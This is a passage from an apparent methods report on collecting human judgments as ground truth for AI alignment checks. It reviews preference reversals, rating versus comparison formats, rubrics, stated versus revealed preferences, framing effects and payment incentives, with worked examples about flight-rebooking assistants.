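Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, found that the usual pattern disappeared under some conditions. They had people price bets in a second-price auction, where the person who asks the least sells the bet at the second-lowest asking price. Reversals appeared in the first round, with or without real money. After five rounds, people's prices generally agreed with their choices, and neither kind of reversal was more common than the other. People who priced the bets individually,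 without a market, had similar results in the first round but different results by the fifth.

Loomes and colleagues suggest that people may have moved their prices towards the price they had just seen, rather than learning from the market what the bets were worth to them. In a second-price auction that price is low, and the price of the $-bet has further to fall because the bet has a wider range of believable values. Cox and Grether's data show that asking prices followed earlier market prices.

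In a later experiment that Braga analyses, the experimenters randomly assigned people to a second-price auction or to one that used the second-highest asking price. In another later experiment, Loomes and colleagues had the 175 students trade in groups of five or seven at the group's median price, which should not push prices up or down overall.

| Auction | Round | Chose P-bet, priced $-bet higher | Chose $-bet, priced P-bet higher |
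|---|---|---|---|
| Selling, second-lowest price | 5 | 16 of 87 | 15 of 87 |
| Selling, second-highest price | 5 | 30 of 86 | 7 of 86 |
| Selling, median price | 1 | 49 of 175 | 10 of 175 |
| Selling, median price | 6 | 42 of 175 | 19 of 175 |
| Buying, median price | 1 | 39 of 175 | 10 of 175 |
| Buying, median price | 6 | 41 of 175 | 12 of 175 |

The usual pattern vanished only where the auction set a low price. With median prices, the two kinds of reversal became somewhat closer in number when people were selling, but the total didn't fall, and practice made almost no difference when they were buying. The students did learn something from the auctions, as the average gap between what they asked for the $-bet and what they would pay for it shrank from £1.46 to £0.53. Loomes and colleagues suggest that practice corrects misunderstandings about how an auction works, but not the mental shortcuts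 that people use to arrive at a price.

A harsher method is to make people lose money when they are inconsistent. Suppose the student who values the $-bet at £5.25 and the P-bet at £3.25, but prefers to have the P-bet, would also buy at those prices. An experimenter can sell them the $-bet for £5.25, exchange it for the P-bet, and buy that back for £3.25. The student is then £2 poorer and has neither bet. Trading on inconsistent prices like this is called arbitrage. In a 1990 experiment by Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu, people who went through such cycles soon stopped reversing, and they carried the lesson over to new bets. Later work found that the lesson also carried over to imaginary lotteries over experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear, and that people could learn it from hypothetical examples without losing any money.

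Loomes and colleagues caution that these experiments reveal little about ordinary markets, because people rarely meet such obvious arbitrage outside confidence tricks. The method also poses a problem for anyone collecting ground truth. The student could avoid the loss by changing either the prices or the choice, and a penalty for inconsistency doesn't show which was wrong. People mostly lowered their price for the $-bet. They also tended to lower their prices for unlikely prizes in separate tasks, which suggests that they had become generally suspicious of long shots. A tester who trained annotators this way would get more consistent answers, but could not be sure that they were the annotators' own views.

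The median-price auctions gave students experience of a market but not of the lotteries themselves. Nobody played out a bet until the end of the session, so the students learned about prices without finding out how often an 81% chance pays. Other research suggests that people may choose differently when they learn the odds by sampling outcomes than when they read a percentage. Loomes and Pogrebna tried to give people some of that feel for the odds by showing each bet as twenty coloured balls, and still found the 117 reversals. But a picture is only a substitute for repeated play, so this is weak evidence against letting people try the options first.

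### An aligned agent that fails

Suppose two AI agents each pick one of the two original bets for the student who prefers the P-bet but prices it £2 lower than the $-bet. The first agent picks the P-bet, as the student would, and the second picks the $-bet. A tester who bases the reward function on the student's prices will calculate that the first agent loses £2 compared with the best option, and will fail it at any tolerance below £2. The second agent will pass. If the tester had instead inferred the reward function from the student's choices, the first agent would have passed and the second would have failed, with no change in what either agent picked.

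The response format can also change how serious a mistake appears. In Loomes and Pogrebna's second experiment, the $-bet was worth £1.63 less than the P-bet on average by the values inferred from choices, but £9.45 more by the stated values. A check that tolerates errors of up to £2 would pass an agent that picks either bet if it used the inferred values. If it used the stated values, it would fail an agent that picks the P-bet, as most participants did.

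None of these experiments asked about AI systems, so applying their results to judgments of AI behaviour is an inference from lotteries. The inference seems most secure when the options trade off how likely a benefit is against how large it is, and people answer in the same units as the benefit. For example, if one coding agent nearly always saves its user an hour and another occasionally saves a week, an engineer might choose the first but give the second a larger number when asked how many hours each is worth. Loomes and Pogrebna cite some evidence from outside gambling, in research on how people value states of health, where directly matching one option to another gave results that differed significantly from people's choices. The inference is weaker for judging whether one reply is more honest than another, because that involves no prize or probability that people might exaggerate when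 giving a number.

If the agent will choose between actions, it is natural to start by asking people to choose between those actions, because the question then resembles the decision that the ground truth is supposed to cover. But choices only rank the options, and setting a tolerance requires amounts. Loomes and Pogrebna's method recovers amounts from choices, but it is slow. In their first experiment, 101 people each answered 180 questions about bets, mostly to value a single pair.

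Loomes and Pogrebna discuss several quicker methods. One is to show people a list of choices in which the sum of money rises with each row, and note where they switch. This is fast, but the answers can depend on the range of sums in the list. Another is to base each new question on the last answer and hide the sequence among unrelated questions. Hiding it seems to help, because people who notice that the questions are closing in on a value may start thinking in terms of prices. A 1990 study of such methods found fewer reversals with a hidden sequence than with an obvious one, though only 21 people took part in the hidden version. A third method is to ask each person a single question and vary the sum between people. Loomes and Pogrebna estimate that this would take 909 people to replace the 101 who valued one bet in their first experiment. It would also give a value only for the group, not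 for any individual.

In the island gridworld from the start, the tester wants to know how long a detour is worth taking to keep the agent out of one water cell. People asked for a number of cells may make one up on the spot. The tester could instead show them pairs of routes, a short one through the water cell and a dry one that is longer by 20, 40, 80 or 160 cells, in mixed order and among other questions. The detour length at which people start to prefer the wet route is an estimate of how far they think the agent should go to avoid the water. The range of detours shown could influence the answers, so it would be worth giving some people a different range and comparing the results.

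## Ratings, comparisons and written instructions for judging AI

People who judge AI systems usually score a reply on a scale, pick the better of two replies, or write down what they want the system to do. A comparison shows which reply a person prefers but not by how much. Scores also give some idea of how strong the preference is, as long as the person uses the scale consistently. A written instruction can include reasons and limits, such as never spending money without asking, that might not come up in hundreds of comparisons. If these formats disagree, as people's choices between lotteries can disagree with the prices they put on them, the ground truth will depend on which format the tester picks.

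### Scores against comparisons

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, ran an early test of this with 500 pairs of replies from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Annotators either scored single replies from 1 to 7 or chose the better reply in a pair, with "equal" as a third option. Four people judged each item, and the main analysis combined the answers of three of them. Bansal and colleagues turned the scores into comparisons by counting the higher-scoring reply as the winner. The table gives the share of pairs with each combination of results.

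| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: reply 1 better | Comparison: reply 2 better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Scores: reply 1 higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Scores: reply 2 higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats gave the same result for 13.3 + 13.1 + 14.2 = 40.6% of pairs, so they disagreed on about 59%, which the paper rounds to 60%. They are more closely related than that figure suggests, because most of the disagreement involves ties. In 12.4 + 15.1 + 8.2 + 9.3 = 45.0% of pairs, one format produced a winner and the other a tie. The formats picked opposite winners in only 7.8 + 6.4 = 14.2% of pairs. Both formats gave a winner in 41.5% of pairs, and they disagreed on the winner in 34% of those, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

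Ratings and comparisons would produce different ties even if everyone's opinion stayed the same. About 80% of the replies scored above 4, so many pairs received the same score even though an annotator might have preferred one reply. In the comparisons, the tie button was marked "Use Sparingly".

The table also mixes the effect of the format with differences between people. An appendix by Bansal and colleagues lists 13 people for the scores and another 13 for the comparisons, although a later paper on judging paintings describes the annotators as the same in both formats. Their data allow a rough check on how much this matters. Within the comparison format, Bansal and colleagues compared one person's answer with the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side was a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. The same scoring applied to the table gives 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1%, so the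 scores matched the comparisons about as well as one person's comparisons matched other people's. This check understates the effect of format a little, because the table compares the combined answers of two groups of three, which should agree better than a single person's answers would. Even so, ordinary disagreement between people probably explains much of the 59%.

Some of the remaining disagreement between ratings and comparisons looks systematic. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question that obeyed a long list of rules, and both replies broke some of them. The people who rated each reply on its own counted the violations and gave the first reply a 4 and the second a 2. Two of the three people who compared the replies chose the second, and one of them explained that it made a riddle and that the first was boring by comparison. Seeing both replies together seems to have drawn attention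 away from the instructions. However, Bansal and colleagues report that contradictions mostly arose between replies of similar quality, where random error could also reverse the order.

The format can also affect which AI system looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model (a program that predicts people's judgments) on scores and another on comparisons, using answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo because human answers were too expensive to collect in bulk. Each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca replies to a prompt, and people judged the picks against replies from an OpenAI model. When people compared the replies directly, the comparison-trained system won 45.1% of the time, the score-trained system 39.2%, and plain Alpaca 33.9%. When people scored the replies, the score-trained system gained 5.0 points over plain Alpaca and the comparison-trained system 4.3. Each system came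 out ahead under the format it was trained on, but only the comparison-trained system's lead was clear, because a difference of 0.7 points across 553 prompts is well within chance. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge and a different type of reward model, the order reversed between formats. The score-trained system led by 47.7% to 42.0% on scores and trailed by 43.9% to 47.3% on comparisons.

Developers often train AI systems on comparisons, so a tester who also collects ground truth for alignment checks as comparisons may give those systems an advantage.

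### The same judges in both formats

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had the same three professional translators judge each machine translation in every format. In one format, they marked the errors in a single translation, and those errors determined its score. In another, on a separate occasion, they only said which of two translations was better or whether they were about the same. The two formats agreed on which translation was better, or that the two were tied, 55% of the time. Since the translators were the same, disagreement between formats is not only due to using different annotators. But no translator repeated a format, so the 45% disagreement also includes any random error they would have shown when judging the same passage twice.

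Ties were more common in the comparisons here (16–19%) than in the scores (about 7%), the opposite of what Bansal and colleagues found. Scores based on error marks are fine-grained and rarely tie, whereas whole-number scores from 1 to 7 often do. How often scores tie may therefore depend more on the scale than on the person scoring.

For whole translation systems, the disagreement largely disappeared. The formats gave the same ranking for nine of the ten pairs of systems, and for the tenth the simple comparison showed no significant preference. A check that averages over many situations should therefore depend less on the format than one that looks at each situation separately. The ε-value definition of alignment requires looking at each state separately, because a single bad state disqualifies an agent.

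Comparisons have a clearer advantage when people use a scale differently, so that one person's 3 is another's 4. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings both ways. On a measure where 1 means that all the experts rank the paintings identically, comparisons reached 0.795 and scores 0.697. Comparisons still had an advantage when the researchers used equal numbers of judgments from each format. But comparisons alone cannot show whether the top painting is good or merely the best of a poor set. The researchers therefore fixed the scale using paintings whose scores the experts agreed on, and used comparisons to order the rest. The study did not test AI outputs, but testers face the same problem when they have to decide whether an AI's behaviour is acceptable.

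### Reasons behind a judgment

An overall rating or comparison does not show what the person was judging. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had one group of people give AI replies an overall score and another group mark ten kinds of error in them. Refusals lowered the overall score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A tester who cares about honesty should therefore ask about it directly. Direct questions are still fallible, since annotators missed more factual errors when a reply had an assertive tone.

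Rubrics, which list criteria and assign points to each, are a more thorough way to ask for reasons. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rubric scoring with simple choices between documents, using 51 practising lawyers as judges. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the documents for 30 legal tasks under instructions to make them excellent, good or intermediate, so the researchers knew which document in each pair was meant to be better. The lawyers chose that document in 66.9% of comparisons. When they scored the documents against a rubric written by other lawyers, it received the higher score only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half.

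Length accounts for much of this difference. The better documents were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues had some lawyers judge new pairs in which the weaker document was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the comparisons' advantage over chance was associated with length. If that share holds for the whole study, length is associated with about 11 of the 16.9 points above chance. Without those points, comparisons would score about 56%, close to the rubrics. This isn't necessarily a bias, because longer legal documents may be better. But the lawyers may have been quick partly because they could see which document was longer.

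Rubrics still show which criterion a document failed, which a developer needs to know to fix the problem. But they can miss qualities that their writers did not think to list. About three-quarters of the comparisons on single criteria were ties, so many of the criteria did little to distinguish the documents.

### Strength of preference and ties

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, show why rankings alone can't settle trade-offs. Suppose two developers both prefer model A's reply to a medical prompt and model B's reply to a spelling prompt, but one cares more about medicine and the other about spelling. Their comparisons are identical but they want different models, so no procedure that uses only the comparisons can give both what they want. The usual remedy is to infer the strength of a preference from how often people choose each option, as in the formula with β.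 This fails here because nearly everyone would reject both a misspelt reply and a dangerous one, so the two mistakes would look equally serious.

Whitfill and Slocum instead asked annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse reply with the better one, and collected 25,000 such judgments. In one experiment, pairs of models differed on only three prompts, so the annotators could also say which model they preferred overall. Training on the stated amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on plain comparisons. The amounts were therefore useful, but nobody had to pay them, and people overvalue unlikely prizes when they state prices. A tester should compare the amounts with choices before using them to set a tolerance.

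A milder way to ask how strongly annotators prefer a reply is to offer the options "slightly better" and "much better". In the human evaluation for *Command A* (2025), a report on an AI model for businesses, annotators score each of two replies from 1 to 5, label common failures, and then choose on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Merging the strong and weak preferences did not change the ranking of the models, but the extra options helped annotators feel confident in their answers. Scores collected side by side depend on the other item in the pair. In *SAM Audio* (2025), an evaluation of software that separates sounds, listeners gave a clip a lower score when they heard it beside a better one.

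The middle option on such a scale is a tie. Without it, people who see no difference have to guess, and their guesses can look like real disagreement. The international standard for this kind of test rules out a "no preference" answer. *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement* (2026) includes one anyway, arguing that it tends to make results more precise, while noting that researchers still debate its effects. People seem to use ties sensibly. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two AI models, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) finds a median tie rate of 11.4%, with more ties between closely matched models.

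The tester also has to decide how to count ties. If 30 people prefer A, 10 prefer B and 60 see no difference, A wins 75% of the votes when ties are dropped and 60% when each tie counts as half a vote for each side. It is better to report all three counts.

### What the extra detail costs

Richer formats do not always take much longer. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports times for annotators who marked passages in two replies before choosing between them. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports times for eight people who scored and compared image captions.

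| Source | Format | Cost relative to a plain comparison |
|---|---|---|
| *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* | Score for one caption | No significant difference in time |
| Whitfill and Slocum | Comparison with a stated amount | 6–10% more time, by the annotators' own account |
| *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* | Comparison with marked passages | 9% more time |
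| Song and colleagues | Errors marked in one translation | About 1.5 times the cost |
| *SAM Audio* | Two scores side by side and a preference | About twice the time |
| Yang and colleagues | Rubric score for one document | About 2.5 times the time |

Annotators do much of their work when they read the replies. Someone who has spent seven minutes reading two long answers can mark the bad passages in another half minute, so a tester who pays for a careful comparison should usually also ask for the reason behind it. Long rubrics are the exception, because the annotator may have to return to the document for each criterion.

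### Instructions against choices

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tests whether people convey their preferences better by describing them or by making choices. In the paper's introductory example, a traveller who asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington may get one with a terrible layover. In the experiment, each of the 267 subjects chose between the lotteries in 13 pairs, then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, saw only a subject's choices, and another saw only the prompt. Both then predicted the subject's choices in 13 new pairs.

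The payment gave subjects a reason to take both tasks seriously. Everyone received $5 and a bonus from one lottery. To select it, the experimenters first drew one of four sets of 13 decisions:

- the subject's own choices in the new pairs
- the decisions of the agent that had seen the earlier choices
- the decisions of the agent that had read the prompt
- the decisions of whichever agent the subject had picked to act for them

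They then drew one decision from that set and played the chosen lottery for money. Three of the four sets came from an agent, so a careless choice or a vague prompt could leave the subject with a lottery they did not want. The subjects did not know that their own later choices would be the standard for judging the agents, so they had no reason to make those choices fit the prompt.

The agent given the choices predicted 74% of later decisions, and the agent given the prompt predicted 71%. The difference is statistically significant but is less than half a decision per person. An agent with no information about the subject predicted 65%, so the choices added nine points and the prompt six. Two choices were enough to match the prompt if they came from the difficult pairs or from pairs designed to reveal departures from standard theory. An agent given two easy choices predicted only 68%, presumably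 because nearly everyone answers easy questions the same way.

The weakness came mainly from what people wrote. When Claude turned each subject's 13 choices into a written description, an agent that read it predicted 73% of decisions. Those descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the subjects' own prompts. Choices helped most for people whose preferences are hard to state as a simple rule. For example, someone may prefer a sure sum to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger sum to a 25% chance of the smaller. This pattern violates expected utility theory, because the second pair of options is the same as the first with both probabilities divided by four. Among subjects who showed no such patterns, the two agents did about equally well.

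People could not tell which approach served them better. Among subjects for whom one agent was more accurate than the other, 56% picked the more accurate agent to act for them, which is not significantly different from chance. Letting each person choose a format is therefore no substitute for testing the formats.

Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, found a similar problem outside gambling. Fifty people made 750 choices about when they would want an AI assistant to help them write. They named urgency as the most important factor, but their choices had almost no relation to urgency and were strongly related to the effort of composing the text. Systems built from what people said predicted 57.7% of choices, compared with 61.3% for systems built from what they chose.

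Both studies measured success against people's choices, which may favour choices over instructions for the same reason that comparisons favoured the comparison-trained system. Instructions might do better if people were asked whether, on reflection, they approved of the agent's decisions. Applying either result to judgments of AI conduct is also an inference. A rule such as "ask before you book anything" takes one line to write, but an agent might need many choices to infer it. A trade-off between price and travel time is more like the lotteries, and a few difficult choices will probably convey it better than a written paragraph.

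An agent given both kinds of information may follow either one. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. The tester should therefore settle such conflicts with the person before using the answers as ground truth.

### A short guide

| What the tester needs to know | Suitable format | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two behaviours people prefer | Comparison with a tie option | Report ties separately, and vary which reply is longer |
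| Whether a behaviour is acceptable | Scores given one at a time | Give examples that fix the points on the scale |
| How much worse one behaviour is than another | Comparison followed by a question about strength | Check the stated amounts against choices |
| What is wrong with a behaviour | Separate questions about each criterion | Leave room for faults that the list omits |
| Firm rules and limits | Written instructions | Test them on a few difficult choices |

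For an assistant that rebooks cancelled flights, the tester might first ask people to write down what the assistant must never do without permission. The tester could then have them choose between pairs of itineraries in which the cheaper one arrives later, and finally ask them whether particular rebookings were acceptable. If someone writes that the assistant must always ask first but accepts a rebooking made without asking, the tester can show them both answers and ask whether the rule has an exception.

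## Wording the question and presenting the options

Ideally, people would give the same answer however the tester worded the question and described the options, a principle called description invariance. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, argue that two descriptions should lead to the same choice if the person choosing would agree on reflection that they present the same problem, even if that person never stops to reflect. A framing effect is a violation of this principle.

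The principle covers only equivalent descriptions. *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects* (Kühberger, 2023) distinguishes these from wordings that emphasise different aspects of an issue, such as presenting aid to the poor as a humanitarian act or as government spending. "The assistant booked the right flight 90% of the time" and "it booked the wrong flight 10% of the time" are equivalent. "Which reply is more helpful?" and "Which reply is safer?" are different questions, and people can answer them differently without contradicting themselves.

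### The disease problem

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports the best-known framing effect. Students imagined a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people and chose between two programs for fighting it. One group of 152 read that the first program would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 read about the same programs in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In the first group, 72% chose the certain program, compared with only 22% in the second.

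Their explanation, prospect theory, is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life matters a little less to them than the one before. The reference point is 600 deaths when the programs are described in terms of lives saved, and zero deaths when they are described in terms of deaths. In a later version of the theory, a typical person values a gain of x at x^0.88. If we ignore the theory's adjustment of probabilities, saving 200 people for certain is worth 200^0.88, or about 106, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth about 93, so the certain program looks better. When the outcomes are counted as losses, 400 certain deaths weigh about 195 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths weighs about 186, so the gamble looks less bad.

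Expertise may not protect judgments from the effects of wording. In a study of lung cancer treatments that Tversky and Kahneman describe in the 1986 paper, some people read how many patients survived each treatment and others read how many died. Of those who read the survival figures, 18% favored radiation, which carries no immediate risk of death, compared with 44% of those who read the mortality figures. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians.

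The disease problem has replicated well, though the effect is smaller than in the original study. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, repeated it in 36 samples with over 6,000 people. They found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, compared with 1.13 in the original, and it hardly varied between countries or between laboratory and online studies. Kühberger reports an analysis of more than 40 similar studies in which 63% of people chose the certain option when it was described as a gain and 41% when it was described as a loss, a gap of 22 points compared with 50 in the original. A later project varied the topic, numbers, probabilities and order of the options, and found an average gap of about 26 points.

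Some critics doubt that the two descriptions are equivalent. For example, a reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the certain program better than intended. After the psychologist David Mandel suggested that readings like this caused the effect, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Exactly*, ran a replication and concluded that the effect persists when the wording is precise.

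A more recent failure to replicate is harder to interpret. In *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, Gaines (2025) adapted the problem to the loosening of COVID-19 restrictions and put it to 1,000 Americans in autumn 2020. The gap was about 5 points and not statistically significant. Most of the 11 other estimates from that year did find the effect, so it is hard to attribute this result to people thinking harder about a danger they are living through. Gaines also worded the gain version as saving "200 of those 600 people", which made the arithmetic easier to see.

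### Decisions the tester cannot avoid

Klein and colleagues also tested several other ways in which presentation can change answers. The table gives each effect in standard deviations.

| What varied | Example | Original effect | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain or loss wording | The disease problem | 1.13 | 0.60 |
| Verb | Whether to "allow" or "forbid" speeches against democracy | 0.65 | 1.96 |
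| Number shown before an estimate | A figure far too high or too low for the height of Mount Everest or three other quantities | 0.93 | 1.17 to 2.42 |
| Range of the answer scale | Hours of television watched per day | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Name beside a statement | George Washington or Osama bin Laden | Not available | 0.32 |
| Order of two questions | Whether each of two hostile countries should admit the other's reporters | 0.16 | 0.30 |

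None of these experiments concerned AI, but alignment checks involve the same decisions. In the original study of verbs, 62% of Americans would not allow the speeches, but only 46% would forbid them. Asking whether an assistant should be allowed to read a user's email could easily produce different answers than asking whether it should be forbidden to.

The reference point often depends on what the tester mentions first. A replacement flight that arrives three hours late looks like a gain compared with a night at the airport and a loss compared with the original booking. The gap between buying and selling prices may have a similar cause, since a seller counts the item as a loss and a buyer counts it as a gain. Stating both sides ("80 travellers get home that day and 20 do not") seems a natural remedy, and it removed the framing effect in a 2001 experiment cited by Kühberger. In Gaines's survey,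 however, more people chose the certain option when they read both sides than when they read either one alone. A two-sided description is therefore sensible but may still bias answers.

The position of the replies and the information shown with them are easier to control. If people tend to pick the reply on the left, showing each reply there half the time will stop this from favouring either one. The tester can hide the name of the company that made each AI system, and leave out figures such as another annotator's score unless the judgment requires them. But someone judging whether an assistant acted safely may need to be told what information the assistant had at the time.

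Some wording changes matter less. Kühberger reports a difference of only about 0.10 standard deviations between persuasive messages that stress the benefits of acting and those that stress the disadvantages of not acting. People rate beef more highly when its label gives the percentage of lean meat instead of fat, but framing effects of this kind shrink or disappear when people can try the product. Letting annotators watch or use an assistant might likewise make them rely less on the tester's description, although these studies did not test that.

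### Fitting people's answers to a preference model

The formula with β describes how reliably people pick the better option. An algorithm that learns from their choices also needs an assumption about what they value in a recording of an agent's behaviour. The formula and this assumption together make up the algorithm's preference model. The partial-return model assumes people compare the rewards each agent collects during the recording. The regret model assumes people compare how far each agent's decisions fall short of the best available.

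In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's answers fit a chosen preference model, whereas researchers usually look for the model that best describes people. Participants judged short routes taken by a delivery van in a gridworld. The van gained 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Each move subtracted 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick, and a coin added 1.

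Suppose two vans start from the same square and make three moves on ordinary road. The first collects a coin but ends four squares further from the destination than the second. The first van scores −2 and the second −3, so the partial-return model predicts a preference for the first. But if only ordinary road lies ahead, the first van will need four more moves than the second to finish. Its best possible final score is therefore 3 points lower, so the regret model predicts a preference for the second.

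The researchers taught everyone the points and excluded people who failed a comprehension test. In each experiment, they randomly assigned people to a control group or to a group that they tried to steer towards one of the two models. The table shows how often people chose the route that each model rates higher, first in the control group and then in the group steered towards that model.

| Intervention | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
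|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantities | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In the first experiment, people saw each route's score, or the points lost by not taking the best route, while they were choosing. Nobody told them to use these numbers, but agreement with the intended model rose by 20 to 27 percentage points. The researchers present this as a proof of concept, because a tester can show these numbers only if they already know the reward function, and then they don't need to ask anyone.

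In the second experiment, people learned to calculate the relevant quantity themselves. They practised on other maps, with feedback on their choices, and then judged 50 pairs of routes without seeing any scores. Agreement with both models rose significantly. When people trained on the van game and then judged a new game about a spaceship, only the partial-return training had a significant effect. The researchers suspect that regret was too tiring to calculate in a second game, and people who had learned it did report more difficulty concentrating. There was also less room for improvement with the regret model, because the control group already agreed with it 73% of the time.

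Rewording the question was the easiest intervention and had the weakest effect. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" raised agreement with partial return by about 10 points, a statistically significant increase. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not increase agreement with regret. Each group had nine people, and the significance tests count individual answers rather than people, so they probably overstate how certain the results are. The final data also exclude 33 of the 60 recruits, who failed the checks on understanding or attention.

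A further experiment added tunnels that moved the van to a random place, so that a good decision could end badly. The researchers wrote one question to steer people towards judging the van's expected final result and another to steer them towards regret. Neither significantly affected agreement with its intended model, but the first significantly shifted answers towards the regret model instead. Researchers can misjudge the effect of a new wording, so testers should measure it.

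In most cases, reward functions learned from people's steered answers led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned from the control group's answers. Partial-return training in the original game was the clear exception, probably because the data contained too few of the comparisons this model needs.

### Do these methods put the answer in people's mouths?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they changed how people expressed a reward function without changing the function itself. They could partly check this because they had set the points themselves. In the three main experiments, each model best fitted the answers of the group steered towards it. If one group had simply understood the points better, its answers should have fitted both models best.

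This is good evidence against one alternative explanation, but training can still lead people to give answers that don't reflect their own preferences. The researchers told the partial-return group that the better path is always the one with the higher score so far, and corrected their practice answers accordingly. In the main task, they asked this group which path had "the highest score so far", which someone can answer correctly while preferring the other path. When asked how often they agreed with the rule, from 1 (never) to 7 (always), the group averaged only 4.2, compared with 6.3 for the group trained on regret, so the partial-return group was following a rule it only partly accepted. Because the trained groups also answered a different question from the control group, the experiment cannot separate the effect of training from that of wording.

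Rewording the question is easier to defend, because it can specify what to judge without indicating which option is better. Otherwise, annotators have to decide for themselves what a word like "helpful" covers, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research showing that they often interpret such words differently. For an assistant that rebooks flights, the tester could ask which booking turned out better, or which assistant made the better decision given the information it had. The right choice depends on what the check is supposed to certify, even if another question would suit the learning algorithm better. The tester can also ask both, since each provides information the other lacks.

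Testers cannot repeat the researchers' check with real values, because nobody has assigned points to an assistant's initiative, and many people will form a view only when asked. If a new question makes people's answers fit a model more closely, the tester cannot tell whether they are expressing the same values more clearly or have formed different ones, so the better fit is not evidence of better ground truth. Testers can still explain the criterion and supply relevant facts, but they should avoid marking practice answers right or wrong when the disagreement is about values.

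### Comparing two wordings

A tester can measure sensitivity to wording directly:

1. Write two descriptions of the same facts. Show both to a few people outside the study and ask whether they mean the same thing.
2. Randomly give each participant one of the two. People who see both may notice the similarity and try to be consistent.
3. Randomise the order of the options and questions separately, and keep everything else the same. This includes what participants believe about the purpose of the study, because people sometimes change their answers when they think they are training an AI system.
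4. Calculate the difference between the answers to the two wordings, with its margin of error.
5. Report that difference alongside the main result.

Suppose 400 people choose between two assistants that rebook cancelled flights. One asks for permission first, and 80 of its 100 travellers get home that day. The other books immediately, and 95 of its 100 travellers do. Half the participants read these figures, and the other half read that 20 and 5 travellers, respectively, do not get home until the next day. The tester avoids the word "stranded", which would add a judgment that the first wording lacks. The table shows how many people choose the assistant that asks first.

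| Wording | Asking assistant listed first | Asking assistant listed second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travellers who get home that day | 63 of 100 | 53 of 100 | 116 of 200 (58%) |
| Travellers who do not | 47 of 100 | 37 of 100 | 84 of 200 (42%) |
| Both wordings | 110 of 200 (55%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |

The shift due to wording is 58 − 42 = 16 percentage points. Its 95% margin of error is

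1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42/200 + 0.42 × 0.58/200) = 0.097,

or about 10 points, so the true shift is probably between 6 and 26 points. Being listed first also gains an assistant about 10 points, but each assistant was first equally often, so this does not favour either one overall.

The majority changes with the wording, as the average harm score did for the two reactor requests, so the combined result of 50% would mislead anyone who saw it alone into thinking the public is evenly divided. The tester should report both percentages and not treat either assistant as the correct choice. If the figures had been 84% and 76%, the wording might still have mattered, but a clear majority would have preferred the assistant that asks first with both wordings. Those figures would be usable ground truth for which assistant people prefer, though less reliable for how many prefer it.

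When opinion is close to evenly split, the shift between wordings has a margin of error of about 20 points with 50 people per wording, so only very large framing effects can be detected. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 770 people per wording. A tester with many questions and a small budget could run the comparison only on questions where a different majority answer would change which AI systems pass.

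## Paying for truthful answers and whether people understand the payment

People who answer questions about an AI system usually lose nothing by being careless or exaggerating. Experimental economists try to prevent carelessness and exaggeration by making people's payment depend on their answers. A payment rule is incentive-compatible if a person does best by answering truthfully, whatever the truth is. Paying sellers whatever price they name, if it is below a secret limit, is not incentive-compatible, because they can gain by asking for more than the item is worth to them.

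Whether a payment rule is incentive compatible depends on the rule and on an assumption about what people want, such as more money. People may still not notice that honesty pays. Economists have tested whether they do by asking questions to which the economists already knew the right answer, and many people got them wrong.

### How a random price rewards honesty

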